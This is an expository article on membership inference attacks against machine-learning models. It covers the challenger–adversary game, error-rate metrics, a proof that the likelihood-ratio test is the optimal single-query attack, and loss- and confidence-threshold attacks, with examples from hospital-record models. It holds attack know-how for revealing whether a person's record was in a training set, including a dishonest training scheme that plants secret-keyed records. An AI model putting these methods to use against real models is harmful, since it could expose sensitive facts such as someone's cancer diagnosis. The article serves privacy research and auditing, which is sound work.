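# The Likelihood-Ratio Test as the Optimal Single-Query Black-Box Membership Inference Attack

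## The membership question and how attacks are scored

A membership inference attack is used to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, assume that the attacker already has the exact record and some access to the model, and doesn't know only whether the record was used in training. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as ordinary users of a model over the internet do.

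The likelihood-ratio test is the best possible attack for an attacker who sees a single output and knows how that output varies across models trained with the record and across models trained without it. The attacker divides the likelihood of the output for models trained with the record by its likelihood for models trained without it, and answers "member" when the ratio is large. Many practical attacks approximate this test with varying accuracy.

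Knowing that someone's record was in a training set is often harmless, but it can be sensitive when the training set is selective. Wired-Gov's *Privacy attacks on AI models* describes a model that predicts from hospital records when a patient will go home. An attacker who establishes membership learns that the person visited one of the contributing hospitals in the period the data cover, though nothing more about the contents of the person's record. Membership in a narrower training set reveals more. Imperial College London quotes Professor Ben Glocker on a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well anti-cancer immunotherapy will work; anyone in that training set presumably had cancer. Membership inference also matters legally. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies only to personal data, so a developer may want to show that a model is anonymous. Slides from the European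 Data Protection Board, EDPB (2025), include resistance to membership inference among the factors relevant to such a claim.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, think people usually overstate the danger of membership inference. If the training set is only a sample of a population, several people may share the details the attacker knows, so a suspected member can plausibly deny being in it. If the training set covers the whole population, learning that someone is in it reveals nothing new. They accept that revealing someone's presence in some datasets, such as one on addiction treatment, can be a breach by itself. Their deniability argument weakens if the attacker holds the complete record, though they would answer that assuming an attacker knows that much is often contrived.

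### Where the test comes from

Geneticists studied the membership question first. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) asked whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture of many people's. At hundreds of thousands of SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter, they compared the person's genotype with the frequencies in the mixture and in a reference population. Someone who contributed DNA pulls the mixture slightly towards their own genotype. Each site provides little evidence, but by summing over all sites they could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. Published frequencies from medical studies could therefore reveal who had taken part, and the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust tightened access to such data, according to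 *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*.

Homer's statistic was a sensible measure of distance, with no guarantee that a better one didn't exist. Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues (2009), in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, supplied the missing limit by using likelihood-ratio statistics to bound what detection could achieve. *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization* gives the statistic as

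L = Σⱼ [ xⱼ ln(p̂ⱼ / pⱼ) + (1 − xⱼ) ln((1 − p̂ⱼ) / (1 − pⱼ)) ]

where xⱼ is 1 if the person has the rarer variant at site j and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is the variant's frequency in the population, and p̂ⱼ is its frequency in the pool. If a variant has a frequency of 20% in the population and 25% in the pool, having it adds ln(0.25/0.20), about 0.22, and lacking it subtracts about 0.06. A large total means that the pool fits the person better than the general population does. (Adding up the logarithms treats the sites as independent.)

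Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended the membership question to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. A classifier doesn't publish frequencies that an attacker could compare with a reference population, so they trained "shadow models", also called reference models, to imitate the target model, using data that resembled its training set. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train a second classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs. One of their targets was a model that Google's prediction service had built from 10,000 Texas hospital stays. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right more than 70% of the time. The model classified patients by procedure, and for more than 20 of the 100 procedures, at least 85% of the records that the attack labelled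 as members were members.

### The game

Comparing attacks requires fixed rules. Researchers borrowed them from cryptography, where security is often defined through a game between a challenger, who sets the puzzle, and an adversary, who tries to solve it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the game as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set from a population of records and trains the target model on it.
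2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on the other, a fresh record from the population that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands this target record, with its true label, to the adversary.
4. The adversary may query the model and may draw more records from the population, for instance to train reference models, and then guesses "member" or "non-member".
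5. The adversary wins if the guess matches the coin.

The game descends from one in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which drew non-members from the whole population and accepted that a "non-member" would occasionally be in the training set by chance. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the reason with a population in which one record accounts for half of all draws. Any sizeable training set almost certainly contains that record, so a challenger who must pick non-members from outside the training set almost never picks it as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" exactly when that record appears wins about 75% of rounds without looking at the model. In real data, where few records repeat, the two versions of the game hardly differ.

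A bigger difference lies in what changes from round to round. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, define one game for the average model and record, in which the challenger draws a new training set, a new model and a new target record every time. They define another for a fixed record. There the target record stays the same throughout. The challenger draws a fresh training set, trains one model on it and another on the same set plus the target record, flips the coin, and hands over one of the two models. The adversary has to work out which one it is. (Further variants also hold the target model, or the rest of the training set, fixed.)

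For a hospital, the random-record game measures the average risk to patients, while the fixed-record game measures the risk to one patient, which can be very different. Hellmich (2026), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes a study in *Nature* of medical models that experts had considered largely secure. Its first author, Moritz Knolle, says that earlier assessments had measured only average risk, and that the risk to individual patients looks very different. Salem and colleagues describe a game in which the adversary chooses the target, typically an outlier, so that the score measures the worst case.

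The likelihood ratio is also easiest to picture in the fixed-record game. We could train thousands of models with the same record and thousands without it, and note each model's output on that record. The outputs of the models trained with the record form its in-distribution, and the outputs of the models trained without it form its out-distribution, a term unrelated to "out-of-distribution" data.

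### What the attacker sees

A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label. In the single-query setting, the attacker queries the model once with the target record and keeps p, the probability the model assigns to the true label, called the true-label confidence. Papers also convert p to two other scales. The loss is −ln p, which training usually minimizes. The logit score is ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any real value.

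| True-label confidence | Loss | Logit score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Confidence, loss and logit score can each be computed from either of the others, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. "Confidence above 0.9", "loss below 0.105" and "logit score above 2.20" pick out the same records. Near certainty, the loss values bunch together. When confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss changes by 0.009, while the logit score changes by 2.3. Carlini and colleagues found that a record's logit score, taken over many models, roughly follows a bell curve, while its loss and confidence do not. This makes it easier for an attacker to fit a simple curve to the scores from a few reference models.

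The attacker loses information one step earlier, by discarding the probabilities on the wrong labels. Even if a rule is proven to be the best one based on p, a rule that uses all the probabilities might beat it.

### Two error rates and one curve

Most attacks compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. Two rates measure an attack's quality at that cut-off. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. In the fixed-record game, these are shares of models, so the FPR is the fraction of models trained without the record for which the attacker answers "member".

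Yeom and colleagues combine the two rates into the membership advantage, which they define as twice the probability of winning the game, minus one. It is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for a perfect attack, and it equals TPR − FPR. To see why, note that the coin is fair, so half of the rounds involve a member, where the attacker is right with probability TPR, and half a non-member, where the attacker is right with probability 1 − FPR. The probability of winning, known as the balanced accuracy, is therefore

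balanced accuracy = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR)

Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives the advantage, TPR − FPR. An attacker who flags 70% of members and 50% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 60% and an advantage of 0.2. A coin value of 0 means "member" in Yeom's game and "non-member" in Carlini's, which matters when comparing the papers' formulas.

A stricter cut-off raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer members. The plot of TPR against FPR over all cut-offs is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Random guessing traces the diagonal, and the advantage at a given cut-off is the curve's height above it.

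### Why the average misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue against balanced accuracy by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Attack A's accuracy is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, so the two attacks tie, each with an advantage of 0.001. If both are run on 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members, and the attacker using A answers "member" only when certain, that attacker identifies 100 members with no false positives. The attacker using B, if B's errors fall evenly, labels 50,050 members and 49,950 non-members as members and cannot tell them apart.

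Real attacks also rank differently by balanced accuracy than by TPR at a low FPR. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and reached 92% accuracy on new pictures. They then ran the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues, which answers "member" whenever the loss falls below one cut-off shared by all records. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found no members. An older attack by Long and colleagues, which answers "member" only for unusual records, had a lower balanced accuracy, 53.5%, but found 2.2% of the members at that FPR. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the whole ROC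 curve on logarithmic axes.

According to *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), balanced accuracy is still useful when both kinds of error are about equally harmful. The paper reports it alongside the TPR at 0.1% FPR. When missing a member is the more serious error, as in copyright enforcement, the framework instead measures how many non-members the attack correctly identifies while missing very few members.

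Even a low FPR can flatter an attack, because members are usually rare. Jebreel and colleagues judge attacks by precision, the share of "member" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction π of the candidate records are members,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

When π is 10%, the attacker above, who flags 70% of members and 50% of non-members, is right in only 13% of accusations. Jebreel and colleagues ask for 95% precision at the same π. By the precision formula, this requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR, which means catching at least 17.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report TPR and FPR because π is usually unknown. That seems right for published results, since anyone with a particular hospital in mind can put in their own π.

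Ye and colleagues also criticize how researchers draw these curves. Only someone who already knows which examples are members can try every cut-off and pick the best one. A real attacker has to choose the cut-off beforehand to keep the FPR at some tolerable value α. The attacker then faces the classic statistical problem of finding the rule with the highest TPR at that FPR.

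## Proof that no attack on the same output beats the likelihood ratio

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for any two hypotheses that each specify the probability of every possible observation. Their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is that the best rule compares the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses with a threshold.

In the fixed-record game, the hypotheses are that the challenger trained the target model with the target record, or without it. Let y be the output the attacker sees, f_in(y) its density under the record's in-distribution, and f_out(y) its density under the out-distribution. (If the output can take only a few values, the densities are ordinary probabilities and the integrals below are sums.) An attack is then a rule R that gives, for every possible y, the probability R(y) with which the attacker answers "member" after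 seeing y. Nearly all practical attacks use only the values 0 and 1, but the proof is neater if we allow the values in between. The attack's two rates are averages of R:

TPR(R) = ∫ R(y) f_in(y) dy

FPR(R) = ∫ R(y) f_out(y) dy

The likelihood-ratio rule L with cut-off k is

- L(y) = 1 where f_in(y) > k · f_out(y),
- L(y) = c where f_in(y) = k · f_out(y), for some fixed c between 0 and 1,
- L(y) = 0 where f_in(y) < k · f_out(y).

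By the lemma, no rule whose FPR is at most FPR(L) has a higher TPR than L. For any tolerable FPR α, we can choose k and c so that FPR(L) = α.

Suppose the attacker's false positive rate can be at most α. Answering "member" on the output y adds f_out(y) to the false positive rate and f_in(y) to the true positive rate, so the ratio f_in(y)/f_out(y) is the gain in true positive rate per unit of false positive rate. Intuitively, the attacker should answer "member" on the outputs with the highest ratios first and stop when the false positive rate reaches α.

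### The proof

Take any rival rule R and consider, for each output y, the product

[L(y) − R(y)] · [f_in(y) − k · f_out(y)]

This product is never negative. Where the second bracket is positive, L(y) = 1 and R(y) ≤ 1, so the first bracket is zero or positive. Where the second bracket is negative, L(y) = 0 and R(y) ≥ 0, so the first bracket is zero or negative, and the product is still non-negative. Where the second bracket is zero, the product is zero.

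The integral of a function that is never negative is not negative either. Multiplying out the brackets and integrating each term gives the four rates:

0 ≤ [TPR(L) − TPR(R)] − k · [FPR(L) − FPR(R)]

Moving the second term to the other side,

TPR(L) − TPR(R) ≥ k · [FPR(L) − FPR(R)]

If the rival's FPR is no higher than L's, the right-hand side is at least zero, so L's TPR is at least as high as the rival's. The Louisiana State University lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing IV* (2010) give this argument for rules that never randomise, and the same argument works when R(y) can lie between 0 and 1.

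The same inequality shows when a rival R can match L. Suppose k is above zero and R has the same TPR as L and no higher FPR. Then both sides of the inequality must be zero, so the two FPRs are equal and the integral of the product is zero. Because the product is never negative, it must be zero everywhere except on a set of outputs with probability zero. Outside that set, R can differ from L only at ties, where the ratio equals k.

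The proof works whether the output y is the true-label confidence, the probabilities for every label, or a million model parameters. It doesn't require y to be normally distributed.

### Ties, and a small case

It remains to show that the attacker can hit any FPR exactly. As k rises from zero, fewer outputs have a ratio above it and the FPR falls. If it falls smoothly, some k gives α. But if many outputs share one ratio, the FPR can jump over α. At the k where it jumps, the attacker always answers "member" above the cut-off and, at the tie, does so with probability

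c = (α − P_out(ratio > k)) / P_out(ratio = k)

where P_out is the probability under the out-distribution. *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) sets out the optimal membership test in this randomised form.

Without randomising, the "best" rule can be silly. The Simon Fraser University lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* give the example of a coin that is either fair or lands heads three times in four. The test uses five tosses and may wrongly call a fair coin biased at most one time in 16. Among rules that never randomise, the best is to answer "biased" after five heads and also after five tails, although five tails are much likelier from the fair coin. Answering "biased" after five tails only uses up the rest of the allowed false positives. This rule catches 23.8% of biased coins. The likelihood-ratio rule always answers "biased" after five heads and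 does so one time in five after four heads, which catches 31.6% at the same FPR. According to the notes, nobody randomises in practice, because people choose an α that doesn't need it. For an attacker who sees confidences with many decimal places, exact ties hardly ever happen.

A membership inference example with only four possible outputs shows how the whole proof works. Suppose the model reports its true-label confidence as one of four levels, which have these probabilities for some target record.

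| Level | In-probability | Out-probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest confidence) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 4 (highest confidence) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 |

Lowering the cut-off adds one level at a time.

| Attacker answers "member" on | TPR | FPR | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| level 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| levels 3 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
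| levels 2, 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| all levels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

So at an FPR of 0.15, the best possible TPR is 0.50. At an FPR limit of 0.25, the attacker always answers "member" on level 4, which uses 0.15 and leaves 0.10. Always answering "member" on level 3 would add 0.25 to the FPR, so the attacker does it with probability 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. The TPR is then 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.62. Without randomising, the attacker can't do better than 0.50, because adding all of level 3 would raise the FPR to 0.40.

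We can also check the proof on a rival attack R that always answers "member" on level 4 and does so with probability 5/6 on level 2. Its FPR is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, the same as for the rule that answers "member" on levels 3 and 4, but its TPR is 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625, against 0.80 for that rule. With k = 1, the product in the proof is 5/6 × 0.15 = 0.125 at level 2, 0.05 at level 3, and zero elsewhere. These add up to 0.175, the difference between the two TPRs.

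### The largest possible advantage

If the attacker cares only about the membership advantage, no FPR needs to be fixed beforehand. For any rule,

TPR(R) − FPR(R) = ∫ R(y) [f_in(y) − f_out(y)] dy

To make this as large as possible, the attacker answers "member" wherever the bracket is positive and "non-member" wherever it is negative. That is the likelihood-ratio rule with a cut-off of 1. The maximum is the total amount by which f_in exceeds f_out, over the outputs where it does. Both densities integrate to one, so f_in must fall short elsewhere by the same total, and the maximum is

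½ ∫ |f_in(y) − f_out(y)| dy

This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same output. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023, *Information Theory*) define it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They show that the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is one minus this distance. In the four-level case the distance is ½ (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.35) = 0.40, the advantage found above. The two error probabilities, an FPR of 0.40 and a miss rate of 0.20, sum to 0.60.

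Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, prove this result for the fixed-record game and define a record's membership leakage as the maximum advantage of any attack. This leakage depends on the record, the training method and the population, but not on any particular attack. The definition is useful because a record that resists all published attacks may still leak a lot to an attacker who calculates the ratio properly.

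The total variation distance doesn't determine the whole ROC curve. Suppose a different record always gives output A in models trained without it, while models trained with it give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The distance is again 0.40, but here the attacker detects membership 40% of the time with no false positives, whereas in the four-level case a zero FPR means a zero TPR. The ROC curve of the likelihood-ratio rule gives the highest TPR that any attack on the same output can reach at each FPR, and its slope is the likelihood ratio. For the four levels, the curve consists of straight segments with slopes 3.33, 1.20, 0.50 and 0.17, and its height above the diagonal is greatest at the corner where the slope drops from above 1 to below 1.

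### Priors and unequal costs

A cut-off of 1 is right for a fair coin and equally bad errors. Outside the game, let π again be the fraction of candidate records that are members, C_miss the cost of overlooking a member, and C_false the cost of a false accusation. The average cost per candidate is

π · C_miss · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · C_false · FPR

The attacker can again decide output by output. Answering "member" on y saves π · C_miss · f_in(y) and costs (1 − π) · C_false · f_out(y), so it pays when the ratio exceeds

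k = [(1 − π) / π] · [C_false / C_miss]

The Simon Fraser notes derive this in a general form, showing that the rule with cut-off λ minimises the miss rate plus λ times the FPR. They then prove the lemma by choosing the λ that gives the required FPR. When the costs are equal, the cut-off depends only on the prior, and the information theory notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) give its logarithm as the log of the prior ratio.

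If 10% of candidates are members and missing a member is as bad as a false accusation, k is 9. No output in the four-level case has a ratio that high, so the attacker with the fewest errors always answers "non-member" and is right 90% of the time. If missing a member is ten times as bad as a false accusation, k falls to 0.9, and the attacker should answer "member" on levels 3 and 4.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership after seeing y are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior π therefore affects the cut-off but doesn't change the order of the outputs, so an attacker who doesn't know π can still rank them correctly.

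The largest ratio also limits precision. Since f_in(y) is never more than 3.33 times f_out(y), no attack on this output can have a TPR more than 3.33 times its FPR. If 10% of candidates are members, at most 27% of an attack's accusations can be right on average, whatever the cut-off. The 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for at this prior would require some outputs with a ratio of 171 or more.

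### Changing the scale and discarding information

An attacker can apply the test to the confidence, the loss or the logit score and get the same decisions. Suppose that at a confidence of p = 0.99 the density is 20 for models trained with the record and 5 for models trained without it, a ratio of 4. Moving to the logit scale multiplies both densities by p(1 − p) = 0.0099, giving 0.198 and 0.0495, so the ratio is still 4. Any invertible change of scale multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

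The choice of scale doesn't affect the exact likelihood ratio, but it matters when an attacker approximates the two densities with normal distributions, which fit logit scores better than confidences.

Discarding part of the output can't help the attacker and may hurt. Any rule that uses only a summary of y is also a rule on y, so the likelihood-ratio rule on y does at least as well. The same argument applies if a service adds random noise to its outputs before the attacker sees them, because every attack on the noisy output corresponds to some randomised rule R on the clean one. Polyanskiy and Wu call the general principle the data processing inequality.

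Discarding information can weaken an attack without lowering its best advantage. Suppose the service in the four-level case reports only "high" for levels 3 and 4 and "low" for the others. "High" then has an in-probability of 0.80 and an out-probability of 0.40. The best advantage is still 0.40, because the rule that achieves it treats levels 3 and 4 the same. But at an FPR of 0.15, the attacker can answer "member" on "high" with probability at most 0.15/0.40, which gives a TPR of 0.30, compared with 0.50 when the service reports all four levels. The summary preserves the best TPR at every FPR only if the attacker can still work out the likelihood ratio from it.

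Carlini and colleagues rely on such a reduction. They start from the distributions of the whole model when trained with and without the target record, to which the lemma applies directly. Nobody can calculate those densities for a neural network, so they replace the model with its loss on the target record, a single number whose two distributions an attacker can estimate. The likelihood-ratio test on the loss is the best attack that uses only the loss, but it may be weaker than the test on the whole model.

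### One cut-off for all records

So far the target record has been fixed. In the random-record game, the attacker sees a pair, the record z and the output y, and wants the highest TPR over all records together. The lemma applies to the pair. If members and non-members come from the same population, with density D(z), then

ratio = [D(z) · f_in(y | z)] / [D(z) · f_out(y | z)] = f_in(y | z) / f_out(y | z)

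In Azize and Basu's derivation, the record's frequency cancels, leaving the record's own likelihood ratio. A single cut-off on that ratio is therefore optimal over all records, even though the densities differ between records.

A single loss cut-off shared by all records has no such guarantee. Let A be the record in the four-level case, and let B be an easy picture that every model recognises, whether or not it was trained on it. For B, levels 3 and 4 have in-probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and out-probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80. The attacker faces A and B equally often and tolerates an overall FPR of 7.5%.

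| Attack | Overall FPR | Overall TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off on the ratio | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| FPR of 7.5% on each record separately | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Common cut-off on the loss | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The ratio for B is never above 1.125, so an attacker with a ratio cut-off of 2 accuses only when the target is A and the output is level 4. The attacker who looks only at the loss has to treat level 4 alike for both records and spends most of the allowance on B, where a low loss means next to nothing. (The loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues has this form.)

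The common cut-off in the middle row is optimal for a particular goal, but it divides the false positives very unevenly. The attack wrongly labels record A a member for 15% of the models trained without it, and never makes this mistake for record B. Someone who needs the same FPR for each person has to accept a lower overall TPR. Azize and Basu note that an auditor looking for the worst leaks may do better to attack an easily identified record on its own.

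For a single record, a cut-off on the loss is exactly the likelihood-ratio test if the ratio falls as the loss rises, because "ratio above k" and "loss below some value" then pick out the same outputs. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives such a case, in which training on a record shrinks the distribution of its loss by a constant factor. The right cut-off still differs between records because it depends on each record's out-distribution.

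The likelihood ratio does not always rise or fall steadily with the output, however. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) considers an attacker who sees a model's numerical prediction, which follows a normal distribution centred on zero for both members and non-members, but with different variances. The logarithm of the ratio is then a constant plus a multiple of the squared prediction. If members' predictions vary more, the best rule is to answer "member" when the prediction is far from zero in either direction. An attacker who looked only for large positive values would miss the members with large negative ones, which are equally common.

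### What the proof assumes

The lemma is proven, so the doubt is about whether its five conditions hold. The proof uses each of them.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows both distributions, because the rule L is built from f_in and f_out. The product in the proof is non-negative only because L switches between its two answers exactly where f_in − k · f_out changes sign. An attacker who works with estimates will sometimes put an output on the wrong side of the cut-off, and TPR − k · FPR then falls by the absolute value of f_in − k · f_out, summed over all such outputs. In the four-level case with k = 1, wrongly putting level 3 below the cut-off lowers the advantage by only 0.05, but wrongly putting level 4 there lowers it by 0.35. So errors matter little where the true ratio is close to the cut-off. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile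 Regression*, identify the unknown densities as the main difficulty in applying the test. Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker can sample from the population and run the same training algorithm, which lets the attacker simulate both distributions.

The proof assumes that each hypothesis is a single distribution. Otherwise TPR(R) and FPR(R) are not single numbers, and there may be no best rule. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it fixes one distribution and composite if it allows a family of them. The Simon Fraser notes give the standard example of a bell curve with mean zero under one hypothesis and a nonzero mean under the other. The best test against a positive mean looks for large values, and the best test against a negative mean looks for small ones, so no test is best against both. An attacker faces a similar problem if the developer may have trained the model for ten passes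 over the data or for a hundred. If the likelihood ratio ranks the outputs in the same order in both cases, one ranking works for both. Otherwise the attacker can assign each case a probability and average the densities. The lemma then applies to the averaged densities, and the resulting rule is best on average, though perhaps not for the model at hand.

The game already averages over the other training records in this way. The attacker doesn't know them, but the challenger draws them at random from a known population, so averaging over the draws gives a single f_in and a single f_out.

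The proof covers only rules R that depend on the output y alone. An attacker who also knows a further fact w can use a rule R(y, w), which the integral over y doesn't cover. For example, the attacker might know the wrong-label probabilities as well as p, or the model's parameters. The lemma must then be applied to the joint densities of y and w, and the new best rule is at least as good as the old one. Bertran and colleagues accordingly describe the test as optimal among those based on a given statistic. Ye and colleagues describe a "leave-one-out" attacker who knows every training record except the target, and consider this attack the most powerful in principle. Such attackers could beat the single-output test without contradicting the lemma, which compares only attacks that use the same information.

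The attacker fixes the query in advance. The densities f_in and f_out describe the model's output on one input, normally the target record itself. Another input has its own densities and its own best TPR. The lemma gives the best decision rule for a given query's output, but not the best query. If the attacker chooses a second query after seeing the first output, y must represent both queries and both outputs, and its distributions depend on how the attacker chooses the second query.

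D(z) cancels only if the challenger draws the record honestly, so that the coin decides membership and nothing about the target record reveals the coin. If members and non-members come from different populations, the ratio for the pair gains an extra factor, the record's frequency among members divided by its frequency among non-members. Ye and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all members are red and all non-members are blue. The attacker then wins every round by looking at the colour, and an auditor would be wrong to report this score as leakage from the model. The factor can also appear by accident, as in the population where one record makes up half of all draws and the challenger almost never offers it as a non-member.

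## Loss and confidence thresholds as approximations of the ratio

The exact test needs the in-distribution and the out-distribution of every target record, which are unknown for neural networks. The simplest attacks avoid this requirement by applying the same rule to all records. Each can be read as a likelihood-ratio test that omits part of the information.

### Guessing from correct classification

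The crudest attack labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) credits the idea to Leino and colleagues. The attack's TPR is the model's accuracy on its training set and its FPR is the accuracy on new records, so its membership advantage is the gap between the two. Song and Mittal tested the attack on a model that sorted shoppers by purchase style and classified 99.8% of its training records and 80.9% of new ones correctly. The gap of 0.189 implies a balanced accuracy of 59.45% for the attack, and they measured 59.5%.

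We can treat this as a likelihood-ratio test, averaged over all records, on a single bit, which records whether the model classified the record correctly. For the shopping model, a correct classification is 0.998/0.809 = 1.23 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, while a wrong one is only 0.002/0.191 = 0.01 times as likely. A mistake is strong evidence that the record was not in the training set, but a correct answer is only weak evidence that it was. An attacker who sees only this bit cannot achieve a TPR above 1.23 times the FPR.

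The correctness attack is hard to defend against, however, because it doesn't need the model's reported probabilities. MemGuard, a defence that Song and Mittal tested, adds noise to those probabilities without changing the predicted label. On a model of Texas hospital records, it reduced the accuracy of the neural-network attacks from MemGuard's original evaluation from 74.0% to 50.3%, but the correctness attack scored 74.2% with and without the defence.

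Yeom and colleagues prove a more general link between overfitting and membership advantage. Suppose the loss can never exceed some bound B, and the attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. Then

advantage = P("non-member" | non-member) − P("non-member" | member)

= (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

The numerator is the generalization error, the usual measure of overfitting. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one, then B = 1 and the attack is the correctness attack. An overfitted model therefore always leaks something about membership. (The loss −ln p has no upper bound, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.)

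The converse is false, because a model can leak membership without an accuracy gap. Yeom and colleagues construct a malicious training algorithm that adds extra records to the training set, generated from the real ones with a secret key. An attacker who has the key queries the model on those extra inputs and checks whether it returns the planted labels. With large enough networks, the attack achieved an advantage of at least 0.9 on three image collections, while the networks' accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The scheme requires a dishonest developer and queries other than the target record. Ordinary training can also leak membership without an accuracy gap, if training on a record makes the model more confident on it when the model would have classified it correctly anyway.

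### One cut-off on the loss

An attacker who sees the true-label confidence can detect such differences. Yeom and colleagues start with an attacker who knows how the model's errors are distributed over training records and over the population. Given the error on one record, this attacker chooses the hypothesis under which that error is more likely, which is the likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1. But both distributions are averages over all records, so the test doesn't take into account which record is the target.

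They work this out for regression models, which predict a number, assuming normally distributed errors with mean zero. Let σ_S be the standard deviation of the errors on training records, σ_D the standard deviation on the population, and r = σ_D/σ_S. If r is above 1, the attacker should answer "member" when the size of the error is below

σ_D · √(2 ln r / (r² − 1))

When errors on new records have twice the standard deviation of errors on training records, σ_S, the cut-off is 1.36 σ_S. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors smaller than this in magnitude, which gives an advantage of 0.32. In experiments with real data, training errors were more concentrated near zero than a normal distribution predicts, and a tighter cut-off of σ_S sometimes did better than the formula's.

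For classifiers, Yeom and colleagues set the cut-off at the average training loss, which developers often publish. This loss-threshold attack takes one query and no reference models, whereas the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues required training hundreds of models. The loss-threshold attack found more than 99% of the members on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its precision was 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, against 72–74% and over 99% for the shadow-model attack. Since half the candidates were members, a precision of 69.4% means that the attack also labeled about 44% of the non-members as members.

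The loss-threshold attack is better at ruling records out than at confirming them. Carlini and colleagues found that the 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest loss were all non-members. Training lowers the loss on nearly every member, so a high loss is good evidence against membership, but a low loss may only mean that the picture is easy to classify.

### Why a confidence threshold is the same attack

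Because the loss is −ln p, a loss threshold of c gives the same answers as a confidence threshold of e^(−c). If the two attacks score differently in an experiment, the experimenters must have chosen the thresholds differently or lost numerical precision. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) suspect that precision was one of the problems with the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. They argue that the attack's neural network in effect learned a loss threshold, but less accurately, because it had to estimate the threshold and compute the logarithm from raw probabilities.

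Attacks that don't use the true label differ from thresholding the loss. Jebreel and colleagues describe one that thresholds the highest probability the model gives to any label, and another that thresholds the entropy of all the probabilities, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of one label. Suppose the model gives probability 0.999 to a wrong label and 0.001 to the true one. The loss is 6.9, which points strongly to a non-member, but both label-free attacks would classify the example as a member.

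On Song and Mittal's model of Texas hospital records, thresholding the entropy gave an attack accuracy of 60.2%, while thresholding the true-label confidence gave 67.8%. They then modified the entropy so that it rises with the probability on any wrong label and falls with the probability on the true one. Thresholding the modified entropy gave 67.7%, so adding the wrong-label probabilities did not improve accuracy here over the true-label confidence alone.

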